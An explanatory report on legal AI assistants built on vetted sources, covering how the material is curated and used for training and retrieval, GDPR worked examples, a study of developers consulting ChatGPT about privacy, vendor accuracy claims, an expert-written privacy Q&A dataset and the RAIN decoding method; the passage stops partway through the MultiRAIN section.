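# AI assistants built on vetted legal sources for legal and privacy advice

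## What vetted legal sources are and how an assistant uses them

A legal AI assistant is a program that answers questions about the law in ordinary language. Lawyers use these assistants for research. People without a lawyer use them to learn their rights and obligations, such as a tenant who has just received notice or a programmer who must decide what an app may do with its users' data. Nearly all of these assistants run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers to questions. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learned from text of every quality, and their answers about the law read just as smoothly when they are wrong. An answer that states something false, or cites a source that does not support it, is usually called a hallucination.

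A vetted source is legal material that a qualified person has selected, written, labelled or checked before an assistant uses it. Legal publishers already pay lawyers to produce such material, and some now build assistants on it. *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws* (Horstmann, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a study that observed software developers working through a privacy problem, called for privacy assistants "curated and fine-tuned on legally vetted sources". Such assistants are meant to give more accurate answers and help people who follow them stay within the law. Whether they do depends on what the lawyer checked and what happens to the material afterwards.

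Suppose a company in Berlin runs a fitness app. Users enter their blood pressure so the app can suggest suitable workouts, and the company wants to use the same readings to choose which adverts they see. Is this allowed under the GDPR, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016)?

An app generally can't use blood pressure readings for advertising unless each user explicitly agrees. Blood pressure is data concerning health, and Article 9(1) prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies. The exception that fits a commercial app is explicit consent. Advertising is also a new purpose, so the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) applies too. Consent must also be freely given. Eduverse's *Lawful bases, consent and special categories* reproduces the test for this alongside Article 9. The test gives particular weight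 to whether a service is conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need, so the company's consent may well fail it if the app locks out everyone who declines the adverts.

### What a lawyer's check establishes

For primary law, meaning statutes, regulations and court decisions, the check establishes that the text is genuine, complete and in force in the right place on the right date. Many people, for example, read the GDPR in a consolidated version, which folds later corrections into a single document. The European Union attaches a notice that this version is purely a documentation tool without legal force, and that the authentic text is the one in the Official Journal. Checking the text does not settle how it applies to an advert.

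Official guidance is a regulator's published interpretation of the law. For instance, Europe's data protection authorities issued an opinion on purpose limitation in 2013, under the law that the GDPR later replaced. A lawyer can confirm who issued a guidance document, whether a newer one has superseded it and how much weight it carries. Guidance is good evidence of how a regulator will act, but it does not usually bind a court.

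Editorial content consists of the explanations, summaries and practice notes that a legal publisher's lawyers write about primary law. Independent commentary also explains primary law. For example, Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* explains that Article 6(4), which lists what to weigh when a company wants to reuse data, is only a test of whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, and not itself a legal ground for processing. A reader new to the GDPR could easily miss that. Vetting adds a competent person's interpretation as of the day of writing, but the text does not update when the law changes.

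Answers written by experts also apply the law to facts. A privacy lawyer who approves an answer about the Berlin app vouches for the conclusion as well as the rule. But the approval covers only those facts, since an answer that is right for an app with a separate consent box is wrong for one that includes the consent only in its terms of service.

Labels are the smallest unit, such as "lawful" or "unlawful", "this clause allows commercial use", or "answer A is better than answer B". Each records a verdict and usually leaves out the reasons. Labels are quick to give and easy to score a model against, but two good lawyers can label the same item differently, each for a defensible reason. In *How we built Thomson*, an insider's account of the model that the publisher Thomson Reuters trained, Kardos-Nyheim (2026) warns that training on such verdicts without reconciling them yields an average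 of incompatible standards.

### Curation, step by step

Curators first choose the documents, and that choice limits every later step. To answer the Berlin question, the collection needs the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive (the EU law that covers cookies), and guidance and court decisions on consent. The curators then check how they may use each document. Statutes are mostly free to reuse, but commentary normally belongs to its publisher, and a licence to read a practice note does not automatically allow training a model on it. Next, the curators convert the files to one format and remove duplicates. If the material is for training, they also remove any text that overlaps with the questions they will later test the model on, because otherwise a good score might only show that the model was trained on the answers.

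Passages also carry tags for jurisdiction and date. The GDPR shows why jurisdiction matters. Since Brexit the United Kingdom has maintained its own version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, and without a tag, passages from the two versions look much alike. But in 2025 the UK Parliament added an Article 8A on the reuse of data for a new purpose, including a special rule for data that a company first collected on the basis of consent. The EU text has no such article.

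A legal source needs to record when each provision came into force and when, if ever, it ceased to be in force. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) describes a corpus in which Chinese law students labelled each provision in 13 amended versions of three statutes with the period it was in force. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) states that a norm is in force at time t only if a legally recognised event at or before t brought it into force and no later event has suspended, replaced or ended it. Publication does not always bring a law into force, since many laws take effect only after a delay. A court ruling can also change how a provision operates without changing its text, so comparing old and new texts will not catch every change.

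A library that serves questions about both past and future actions has to keep superseded law and file it under the dates it was in force. Superseded law should be removed if the library is used only for advice about future actions, but removing it can be a mistake when the advice concerns something that has already happened. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German police officer who ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge who was available. The order would be lawful under today's code, but the amendment that allows it took effect in August 2017, so the officer acted unlawfully.

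Experts then review what is left. This step probably varies most in quality, since "expert-reviewed" can mean either a quick look at a sample or a line-by-line check. For work where several lawyers write labels or score answers, Kardos-Nyheim describes calibrating them against worked examples and monitoring how much they agree. A drop in agreement is treated first as a sign of unclear instructions, and only then as a possible error by a lawyer.

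The curators also split the documents into passages for retrieval. Cutting every 500 words is simple but can separate an exception from its rule. The Statutory Research Assistant, described by Prior and colleagues, instead divides each code by provision and labels each passage with its place in the hierarchy, its defined terms and its cross-references.

The law also changes. The EU is currently negotiating amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which includes proposed new rules on sensitive data. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own. Whoever maintains the fitness-app library has to track the proposals but must not add them before they become law.

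### Putting the material into the model

Training changes the model itself, by adjusting the millions or billions of numbers (its parameters) that determine what it writes.

In continued pretraining, developers take an existing model, called the base model, and train it further on large amounts of plain text from one field. For law, this text includes statutes, judgments and practice notes, and the model is trained to predict each next token, which is a word or part of one. After enough text about Article 9, the model becomes likely to continue a sentence that begins with health data and the GDPR with a prohibition and its exceptions. As the model learns law, it may get worse at other things, such as following instructions, a known risk called forgetting. Developers commonly counter this with replay, which means mixing general text back into the training material. *Thomson*, the technical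 report on the Thomson Reuters model (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), describes this method.

Fine-tuning uses example questions with approved answers or labels. For a question x and an approved answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

L(θ) = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ), summed over t = 1, …, T

where θ stands for the model's parameters. In words: take the probability that the model gave to each token of the approved answer, given the question and the tokens before it; take the logarithm of each; add them up and put a minus sign in front. Suppose an answer has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With natural logarithms the loss is about 1.02. If training lifts them to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, the loss drops to about 0.26. Some developers divide by the number of tokens, so that long answers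 do not count for more than short ones.

This formula measures closeness to the approved wording, not legal correctness, so it treats a mistake in an approved answer the same as a correct statement. "May" and "may not" can differ by a single token, which is only one term in a long sum. The lawyer's check on the examples is valuable because it can catch mistakes that the formula cannot.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the Berlin question. A scorer, often a second language model (a model judge), compares each answer with a rubric, an expert's list of what a good answer must contain. An answer gets one point for recognising health data, another for requiring explicit consent, and another for asking whether users can refuse. Training then shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It does little to teach the model a point that the expert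 left off the list, because including that point doesn't raise the score.

A model that relies only on its training answers questions from its parameters, without consulting any document. If it cites Article 9(2)(a), the number comes from those parameters too.

### Looking the material up

Retrieval leaves the parameters alone and supplies documents with the question. A separate model turns every passage in the library into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the question. The system then ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to the question's, typically with the cosine of the angle between them:

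similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A value of 1 means that the vectors for the question q and the passage d point the same way, and a value near 0 means that they have little in common. The system passes the top few passages to the language model and instructs it to answer from them and cite them. For the Berlin app, a good search would retrieve Article 9(1) and its consent exception, Article 5(1)(b), and perhaps Helbing's note on Article 6(4). The user can open each citation to read the source.

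This has a large practical advantage, because one can update the assistant by updating the library, without retraining the model. The weak spot is the ranking. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) points out that a correct legal answer may depend on whether a provision was valid on a given date, or on which larger part of the statute determines its scope, and similarity of meaning captures neither. The tags help because they let a system filter by jurisdiction and date first and rank only what remains.

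A system can combine the two routes by giving a model trained on legal material a legal library to search. In many newer systems, the model itself determines when to search and what to search for.

### Where an answer goes wrong

The simplest failure is a missing document. If the library holds the GDPR but not the ePrivacy Directive, the answer may deal well with health data but omit the rules on the cookies used to deliver the adverts. The same gap in the training text has the same effect but is harder to find, because there is no list of contents to inspect.

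The system can also fetch the wrong passage when the right document is available. The UK's Article 8A and the EU's Article 6(4) both refer to "any link" between the old purpose and the new one, so their vectors probably lie close together, and the system may give a German company British law. A model working from memory can similarly confuse two texts it saw in training. Where the model controls the search, it may also fail to search at all.

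The model can misread a passage even when it has the right one. It might read Article 6(4) as permission and conclude that the company may go ahead because the purposes are linked. Helbing's note is meant to prevent that error, which is a fair reason to include commentary in a library as well as statutes.

An assistant can also fail by accurately quoting a real source that is out of date. Until the end of 2024, a German tenant who objected to a termination on grounds of hardship had to do so in writing, with a signature. Since January 2025, an email has been enough. A model whose training ended before the change has only the old rule in its parameters, and an outdated library will supply that rule with a citation. Prior and colleagues, who use this change as a test question, propose extracting the date of the facts from the question and using only the versions of the law in force on that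 date.

The last error is applying the law incorrectly to the facts. The assistant finds Article 9 and correctly states that explicit consent is necessary, but then approves the Berlin app because users tick a box, overlooking that the app will not start unless they do. Adding statutes to the library does not directly fix this error, but expert-written answers might if they cover similar enough cases.

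These failures can look identical to a user. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of test questions on Thai law, separates some of them by posing questions with no documents, with a search tool, and with the relevant law already supplied. Errors that occur when the law is already supplied can't be caused by the search.

### Four things to measure

Accuracy is whether the answer states the law correctly and reaches the right conclusion. Citation support is whether each cited source backs the claim attached to it. An answer can have either one without the other. A misgrounded answer gets the law right but cites a source that does not support it. An answer to the tenant that faithfully quotes the 2024 text is wrong, even though the cited source fully supports it.

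Developers' names for their measures can blur this distinction. Thomson Reuters (2026) reports a "factuality" score, which it obtains by extracting the claims from an answer and checking whether the cited sources provide evidence for them. In this report's terms, this is citation support. It is useful, particularly for a lawyer who must be able to defend every reference, but it would not catch a faithful quotation of repealed law.

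Completeness means that an answer includes everything necessary, and scorers usually measure it against a rubric. Kardos-Nyheim gives the example of a hard research question that needs fifteen separate points, where an answer with only nine still looks plausible. All nine may be accurate and properly cited. For the Berlin company, an answer that says only "get explicit consent" omits the condition most likely to cause trouble, that users must be free to refuse.

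Compliance means that someone who acts on the answer ends up within the law. It is the company's goal and the hardest of the four to measure, because it depends on what happens after the assistant answers. The developer still has to understand the answer, build a consent screen that works, and keep blood-pressure readings out of the advertising system for everyone who declines.

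## Thirty developers ask ChatGPT about a fitness app's privacy duties

Horstmann and colleagues gave 30 software developers a problem much like the Berlin company's. They wanted to know where developers get privacy advice when no lawyer is available, and how much it helps. The developers could use their own knowledge, the web and ChatGPT. None of the three was enough, and the call for assistants built on vetted sources is based on that result.

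### The app and the lawyer's list

The developers were freelancers from 17 countries, with an average of eight and a half years of experience. The researchers recruited them on the job site Upwork and paid them $60 each. They didn't mention privacy in the job advert, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. Each developer read a description of an imaginary app similar to Strava. The app, which is available worldwide, records workouts and, if the user wishes, health data such as blood pressure. It stores the data on Amazon's cloud servers and uses it to recommend workouts, sell sports products and personalise adverts.

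One of the researchers, who had worked as a data protection lawyer for five years, helped the team mark ten points in the description that could lead to a GDPR violation if nobody dealt with them. The app collects more data than it needs, sets no date for deleting it, and transfers it outside the EU. It shares location data, as well as sharing data with the hosting company. It processes personal data for adverts and for profiling. It also reuses data for three new purposes: recommendations, improving the app, and advertising. The list also included suggested measures for each point, such as a data processing agreement with the hosting company.

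Each developer spent ten minutes thinking unaided and then, in random order, ten minutes on the web and ten with a paid ChatGPT-4 account. They thought aloud and used a document to list the issues and measures they found. The researchers counted how many were new in each session.

### What each source added

| Source | Mean new issues and measures | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 5.23 | 5 | 10 |
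| Web | 1.8 | 1.5 | 8 |
| ChatGPT | 9.87 | 4.5 | 74 |

The mean number of entries developers got from ChatGPT was almost twice the mean number they thought of themselves. The medians are much closer, and ChatGPT's is lower. The means differ so much because some developers pasted ChatGPT's answer into their document, where every item counted. Leaving out the one person with 74 new entries would cut ChatGPT's mean to about 7.7.

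The median slightly understates ChatGPT's contribution, though, because developers always worked unaided first and had already listed the obvious points. A fairer comparison uses only the second session, in which developers using the web added an average of 2.4 entries (median 3) and those using ChatGPT added 9.73 (median 6). Developers who tried the web after ChatGPT typically found nothing new. So ChatGPT was the better tool for ten minutes' work, at least for producing entries.

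But an entry, such as two-factor authentication, could count without being one of the lawyer's ten points. A long list can therefore still omit the issue that gets the company fined, so the counts for individual issues are more informative.

| Issue | Developers who talked about it | Developers who wrote it down | ChatGPT replies that raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting too much data | 30 | 23 | all |
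| Sharing with third parties such as the host | 27 | 13 | 25 |
| Transfer outside the EU | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Reuse for adverts and recommendations | 21 | 1 | 17 (adverts), 12 (recommendations) |
| Reuse for improving the app | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Sharing location data | 8 | 2 | 6 |

Horstmann and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT mostly offered generic good practice and rarely identified issues specific to the app unless the developer asked. Location sharing fits that description well. Reusing data for adverts fits it less well, since ChatGPT raised it in more than half of the chats (the researchers appear to count each developer's chat as one reply). Most developers discussed it at some point, but only one included it in their document. The researchers suggest that developers may have had trouble understanding the information or relating it to the task.

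The developers' questions were also part of the problem. Only 21 of the 30 gave ChatGPT the app's description, either pasted or summarised, so it couldn't warn the other nine about the app's location sharing.

### Why reuse is easy to miss

All three reuse issues concern the GDPR's purpose limitation rule. Article 5(1)(b) requires a company to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and bars it from later processing the data in ways incompatible with them. In practice, the company has to define the purpose when it collects the data and check every later use against it. If a new use is incompatible, the company needs a separate legal basis. In the list, the lawyer suggests informed consent for all three reuses in the app.

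When an app starts using data for a new purpose, little changes in the code. The blood pressure reading stays in the same database column, and one more function reads it. The app collects nothing new and may not send anything to another company. Someone who looks for privacy problems by tracking data as it leaves the system will see nothing wrong.

Sixteen developers correctly listed "purpose limitation" as a measure, but almost none applied it to the adverts and recommendations in the description. A lawyer would make that connection without much thought.

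### How far the developers trusted ChatGPT

Developers generally said they doubted the accuracy of AI assistants but still preferred them. In the closing survey, 22 of the 30 rated the assistant very or extremely useful, compared with 20 for the web and 10 for their own knowledge. They mainly liked the assistant's speed and clear structure. Seven people preferred the web, mostly because they trusted it more.

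One developer asked ChatGPT whether its privacy advice was trustworthy. It replied, "Yes, you can trust these suggestions regarding data privacy", and justified this by saying that the suggestions followed accepted standards, best practices and regulatory frameworks. It named none of them, so the developer had no way to check the claim.

Another developer pasted an academic paper that proposed blockchain as a remedy for privacy risks in fitness apps into the chat and asked for a summary. ChatGPT then began suggesting blockchain contracts for managing consent, which it did in no other session. This is a small but good argument for vetting sources, because ChatGPT can base its advice on any text in the prompt.

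Official guidance was easy to reach in the web sessions, but only seven developers opened a government website, while 26 read blog posts and 17 read other companies' privacy policies. The participants found official documents too hard to interpret and apply. They lacked vetted material they could use, so an assistant that explained the official text in plain words might help even if it added no new legal material.

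### A need, and an untested remedy

Horstmann and colleagues call for assistants built on vetted sources and cite a set of expert-written privacy answers as a model. They want advice that no longer depends on which material is most popular or best marketed. They also ask for clearer official guidance and for assistants that disclose their limits.

None of the 30 developers used the recommended kind of assistant, one built on vetted legal sources, so we can't tell from the study whether it would have done better than ChatGPT. A direct test would give developers the same app and ten minutes, have them use the same model with and without a library of those sources, and have a lawyer score both sets of documents against the ten issues.

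There is some reason to expect vetted sources to have a modest effect, because vetting mainly prevents false statements, and the study measured what ChatGPT's answers covered, not how often they were wrong. Good sources might make the advice less generic, but they wouldn't help the nine developers who never described the app, and would probably do little for those who read about reuse and didn't write it down.

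### Would a newer model do better?

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is several generations old. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with a current model, but some related studies give an idea of what has changed.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested language models that answered 149 questions with passages retrieved from the GDPR. When the system searched by matching words, the share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim fell from 31% for GPT-4 to 20% for GPT-5. When it searched by vectors, the share rose from 20% to 36%. Much of that rise came from claims that the passages neither supported nor contradicted. Counting only contradicted claims, the share fell from 15% to 11% with word matching and from 11% to 5% with vector search. Retrieving the official text of the law therefore did not eliminate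 outright errors. Questions framed for legal experts generally produced fewer hallucinations than questions framed for ordinary citizens, which is a concern for developers without legal training.

A second experiment tested how models draft data protection impact assessments, the written analyses of risks to users that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. Such an assessment is also on the lawyer's list of measures for the fitness app. In *From Regulation to Implementation*, Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026) had five models draft assessments 20 times for each of four prompts, and measured how consistently the same fields appeared across drafts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.57 when it chose the sections itself, 0.51 with the relevant GDPR passage copied into the prompt, and 0.77 with a checklist of 21 required items. GPT-4o scored 0.49 with the GDPR passage and 0.77 with the checklist.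 This suggests that the text of the law alone is a poor guide for a model, and that someone has to turn it into concrete requirements first.

Claude's drafts were highly complete with every prompt, though. Bücheler and colleagues report that drafts across the five models frequently left out items including storage limits, data minimisation and users' rights. A strong current model would probably find more of the fitness app's ten issues than GPT-4 did, provided it saw the whole description.

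Getting developers to describe their app is a separate task. Li, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAkinator*, built a program that does this with multiple-choice questions about the design, such as how long the app keeps each kind of data. In a test with 24 participants, those who used it identified 47% more key privacy decisions in 73% less time than those who filled in the standard worksheets of NIST, the US standards institute. The gain is large, but the test didn't compare the program with a chat assistant. Li and colleagues also used a language model to draw some of the program's design choices from 10,000 news articles about privacy, which aren't a lawyer-vetted legal source. The program records each decision as the developer makes it, which might have preserved some of the points that the fitness-app developers discussed but never wrote down.

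### What the sellers have built

Several companies already sell roughly what Horstmann and colleagues asked for. Their descriptions and results below are company claims.

k-ID sells compliance tools for games and apps that children use. In k-ID's *Introducing neimo.ai*, the company describes its assistant, Neimo, as "trained exclusively" on its own database of legal requirements and other vetted sources, including legislation, official guidance and enforcement notices. "Trained" is probably loose wording. Elsewhere the company credits Neimo's retrieval, and in a later description k-ID states that Neimo "isn't an LLM" at all, but research written and checked by people for AI agents to consult. On that account it is a vetted library. k-ID puts its size at more than 5,000 primary sources from over 200 jurisdictions, and its launch statement for use inside other AI tools leaves the final decision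 with lawyers.

There is little evidence for Neimo's accuracy. In k-ID's *Benchmarking neimo.ai*, the company's lawyers marked the answers that free September 2025 versions of three rivals gave to 20 closed questions. ChatGPT and Perplexity each got 65%, and Grok got 60%. Neimo got no score because its own answers, once validated by k-ID, were the answer key, so the test couldn't find mistakes in them. k-ID also chose areas where Neimo was already "confident and correct".

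All three rivals answered 13 when asked at what age a child in Denmark can consent to data processing. k-ID cites a Danish statute of March 2024, officially available only in Danish, that sets the age at 15. ChatGPT and Grok both said Egypt has a right to data portability, which it does not, and both had relied on the same inaccurate website.

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), an independent study, supports the idea that general-purpose models are weaker on less familiar law. It compares three models on the GDPR and Saudi Arabia's data protection law. When asked directly for the relevant article, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR and 6.5% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law, where they mostly gave a wrong article number with confidence. A vetted library seems most likely to be worth its price for less familiar laws like this one, and less likely for the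 well-known parts of the GDPR.

Osano, which sells privacy management software, has an assistant that retrieves passages from regulatory sources and cites the article behind each answer. Osano says that its software monitors those sources for changes and that users can pass difficult questions to certified staff. Osano's main evidence of accuracy is that the assistant passed the official practice exam for the CIPP/US, a widely recognised American certificate in privacy law. The company's announcement doesn't give the score or list the questions the assistant got wrong.

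General-purpose models had already passed a sample version of that exam by August 2025 without looking anything up. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (Witherspoon, Aye and Hao, 2025), a study from the company Superset Labs, tested ten models on the 90 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 got 93% right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 91% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90%. A safe pass is about 83%. Osano's pass therefore shows that its assistant has a broad grasp of American privacy law, but not that the regulatory sources contributed anything. To show that, Osano would have to publish its scores with the sources switched on and off, ideally for state privacy laws, where the ten models averaged only 66%.

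Witherspoon and colleagues caution that the exams do not cover all the work and judgement the profession requires. An exam question provides the relevant facts, covers one issue and includes the right answer among four options. The 30 developers were given a description of an app and had to notice for themselves that sharing a runner's location was a problem.

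## Privacy answers written by lawyers and dialogue designers

The expert-written privacy answers that Horstmann and colleagues recommend as a model come from the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits in Germany. *Expert-Generated Privacy Q&A Dataset for Conversational AI and User Study Insights* (Leschanowsky, Salamatjoo and colleagues, 2025) presents 103 answers to 42 questions about what Amazon's voice assistant Alexa does with users' data. Conversation designers edited the answers so that ordinary people could follow them, and a lawyer reviewed them for legal accuracy.

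The answers are about Amazon and are meant for users who want to know what happens to their data. A developer deciding what an app may do with blood pressure readings needs answers about the law, so an assistant for developers could use the same method but little of the content.

### What the GDPR demands of an answer

Article 12 of the GDPR requires companies to tell people how they use personal data in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, in clear and plain language. Articles 13 and 14 list what companies must disclose, including why they use the data, who receives it and how long they keep it. Leschanowsky and colleagues condense these requirements into preciseness, comprehensibility and accessibility, relying on 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities. Under those guidelines, people should not be "taken by surprise" by what a company has done with their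 data, and should not have to search for this information. The researchers take this to mean that a voice assistant should answer the question when the user asks it.

These requirements conflict. A precise answer includes the conditions and exceptions, and each one makes the answer longer and harder to follow. This is worse for listeners than for readers, because listeners can't skim or reread a sentence. Making an answer short enough to follow by ear means deciding what the user can do without, which takes both legal knowledge and a feel for conversation.

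*No More Trade-Offs. GPT and Fully Informative Privacy Policies* (2024) explores another approach, in which the company publishes an exhaustive policy and a chatbot answers each user's questions from it. The researchers tested ChatGPT on the policy of an imaginary food delivery company. They instructed it to mention everything relevant in the text and not to shorten its answers with phrases like "for example" or "such as". Answers written this way may be precise, but they can easily become long lists.

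### From marked sentences to written answers

Earlier projects mostly answered questions by quoting the privacy policy. In *Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, Ravichander, Black and colleagues (2019) built PrivacyQA, a collection of 1,750 questions about the privacy policies of 35 mobile apps. Crowdworkers wrote the questions after seeing an app's description and screenshots, but not its policy. Seven experts with legal training then marked the sentences in the policy that helped answer each question.

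The best model of the time had an F1 score of 39.8 out of 100 at finding the sentences the experts had marked, against 68.9 for humans. F1 combines the share of marked sentences the model found with the share of its choices that were right. The experts agreed on 74 of a sample of 100 questions, and they disagreed more often about what the user meant (11) than about what the policy meant (3).

A quoted sentence can't misstate the policy, but it is as hard to read as the rest of the document. The Fraunhofer group's *Experts-in-the-Loop* (Kolagar, Leschanowsky and Popp, 2023) therefore proposed that lawyers and conversation designers write new answers together, possibly with help from language models, and keep monitoring and improving them.

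### How the team wrote the answers

To collect questions that people might really ask, the researchers first gave 11 internally recruited participants a story about a voice assistant called Silvia. When its owner asks it to order roses for Mother's Day, Silvia says that the owner's mother doesn't like roses, and later mentions the street where she lives. The participants wrote 264 questions that the worried owner might ask, covering nine kinds of information, such as location, contacts and voice recordings. The researchers then added questions from PrivacyQA and a similar collection to reach a total of 400.

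That was too many for the experts, who were hard to recruit and needed a lot of time for each answer. The researchers used a program that compares sentences by meaning to pick the most representative question for each combination of information type and data practice, such as sharing contacts with third parties. They also dropped questions that Amazon's policy did not answer well enough, which left 42. That makes sense for a set of model answers, but real users will ask those questions too, and the dataset has no examples of how to tell someone that the policy is silent.

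Next, the researchers collected the relevant passages from Amazon's European privacy policy and Alexa's help pages by hand. They had tried using GPT-4, but it relied more on its general knowledge than on the documents and produced untruthful, unusable excerpts. Two researchers then independently drafted answers from the passages, producing at least two for each question. A certified privacy technologist looked for answers that did not protect privacy, and the team removed them. Three conversation designers with one to five years' experience revised the rest to make them clearer and more natural in conversation.

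The lawyer, a specialist in data protection and IT law with more than five years' experience, reviewed the answers last, and the team revised them again based on the feedback. This order is sensible because a designer who simplifies a sentence can change its legal meaning without noticing. Leschanowsky and colleagues call the process iterative, though they describe only one round with each kind of expert. They also acknowledge that lawyers interpret policies differently, so another lawyer might have approved different answers.

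### What the answers leave out

One of the 42 questions is whether the assistant can pull information from the user's phone calendar. Alexa replied that there was nothing on the calendar for the next 30 days. According to Amazon's help text, users can link their calendar in the Alexa app to let Alexa add, delete or update events; Amazon then stores a copy in the cloud, and anyone using the user's Alexa devices might have access to it.

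The team's first answer covers all of this in three short sentences: the user can link the calendar, other people with access to the devices can then manage events, and the calendar is in the cloud. The second answer explains that the user can give Alexa permission to change events and that others who use the devices might see what is in the calendar, but it doesn't mention the cloud. In the user study, two participants praised the second answer, one of them because the word "permission" made it clear that the user had consented. The first answer is still better for someone who cares where their data is.

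In another exchange, the answers leave out more. The user wants to change their name, and the passage from Amazon's policy includes a warning that the company usually keeps a copy of the old information for its records. Both of the team's answers omit this and just tell the user which settings to open. They are much easier to follow, but a user might be surprised to learn later that Amazon still has the old name, and the guidelines are meant to prevent that kind of surprise.

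Both answers to "Who can access my voice recordings?" tell users where to find their own recordings, but neither covers whether anyone else can listen to them. The passage the team based the answers on doesn't cover this either, so the fault probably lies in the choice of passage. A lawyer who compares an answer with its source will find that they match, and may not ask whether the source answers the question.

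### What four readers thought

Leschanowsky and colleagues compared Alexa's replies, the policy excerpts and, for each question, the two of their own answers that differed most in meaning. They first measured the language and then asked four people to compare answers to five of the questions.

The participants, two men and two women with an average age of 30, all had expertise in linguistics. For each question, they saw three of the four kinds of answer and picked the best and the worst separately for quality (how well an answer met their need for information), usefulness, difficulty and how "lawyerly" it sounded. This works out at 15 showings of each kind of answer per measure, so the table gives counts instead of the published percentages.

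| Kind of answer | Reading level (US school grade) | Number of different words | Best quality, of 15 | Most useful, of 15 | Most difficult, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa's reply | 3.5 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Policy excerpt | 11.3 | 46.5 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| First expert answer | 8.4 | 22 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Second expert answer | 8.0 | 23.5 | 8 | 8 | 3 |

The reading levels and word counts are medians. Alexa's replies are the easiest to read mainly because many of them are short statements like "Sorry, I don't know that." Alexa gave no response to five of the 42 questions and answered only four correctly, so it is a weak baseline. The researchers collected its replies in January 2023 and found no drastic changes when they checked again in January 2025. Amazon has since expanded Alexa's generative AI features, and a current version might do considerably better.

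The expert answers are about three school grades easier to read than the policy excerpts, and participants rarely found them the most difficult. But on quality, the expert answers were ahead of the excerpts by just one choice in 15, and one participant described some of the expert answers as "very evasive and vague". Participants liked the excerpts for being thorough and nearly always found them the most lawyerly.

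The user study is too small to support firm conclusions. Its four participants were linguists from the researchers' own circle, who are probably better than most people at following complicated sentences, so the study may understate how much simpler wording would help ordinary users. It also didn't test whether participants understood the facts correctly after reading an answer. No second lawyer assessed the finished answers, so the claim that they are legally precise rests on the process that produced them. The answers about names and voice recordings suggest that this process can miss things.

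### Can a language model write them instead?

Forty-two fixed answers can't cover everything people ask. A follow-up paper, *Transparent NLP* (Leschanowsky, Kolagar and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a language model could write answers of similar quality from Amazon's own documents.

Their basic system used retrieval alone. It fetched three documents for each of the 42 questions, passed them to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model with seven billion parameters, and told the model to use no other knowledge. Eight other systems used the same retrieval but added an alignment step, which scores the answer as the model writes it and steers it towards qualities such as correctness or readability.

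The systems worked from the policy and help texts, and their answers were judged against the experts' answers. So the experiment shows how closely a model can imitate vetted answers, but not whether it would do better with those answers among its sources.

### How RAIN scores and rewinds

A language model can't normally take back a token it has written, so a bad start can spoil the whole answer. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, developed a method that lets a model try out several continuations before committing to one. The name stands for Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference. It needs no further training, and works as follows:

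1. The model proposes several ways to continue the answer, each a short run of tokens.
2. The program picks one to explore, using the formula below.
3. The model judges the text so far. For comprehensibility, it chooses between "comprehensible" (+1) and "incomprehensible" (−1). The program asks twice with the options swapped, in case the model simply prefers option A, and takes the average.
4. The program updates the value of every piece of text on the path it has just explored. A piece's value is the average score of all the texts tried so far that begin that way. Alternatives with a similar meaning get a smaller update.
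5. The model proposes further continuations from the end of that path. The program then rewinds to where the search began and returns to step 2.
6. When the most explored option has a high enough value, or the program reaches its limit of attempts, it keeps that option permanently and starts a new search from there.

In step 2 the program chooses the option with the highest

v + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

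where v is the option's value, p is the probability the model gave it, n is how often the program has explored it, N is the total number of explorations of all the options, and c is a constant. The first term favours options that have scored well. The second favours likely options that the program has hardly tried, so that one lucky early score doesn't decide the matter.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to starting the calendar answer with a long opening copied from the help text, and 0.3 to starting it with "Yes, if you link it in the app". The program has tried each once, and the model rated the long one incomprehensible (−1) and the short one comprehensible (+1). With c set to 2, as in the original experiments, the long opening gets −1 + 0.85 = −0.15 and the short one gets 1 + 0.42 = 1.42. The program therefore explores the short opening further, even though the model was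 twice as likely to write the long one.

Li, Wei and colleagues designed RAIN mainly to make models less harmful. With the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, it raised the share of harmless answers from 82% to 97%. But the method relies on the model being a decent judge of its own text. In tests, the largest LLaMA-2 model recognised harmful answers with 98% accuracy, while the seven-billion-parameter versions reached 52%, hardly better than chance. Mistral-7B-Instruct is about as small, which is a reason to be cautious about the scores it gives itself, although it has had more training in following instructions and judging clarity is a different task.

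### Steering towards two goals at once

RAIN follows a single score, so it may make an answer clearer at the expense of its accuracy. *Transparent NLP* therefore introduces MultiRAIN, which replaces the value v in the formula with a combination of several scores:

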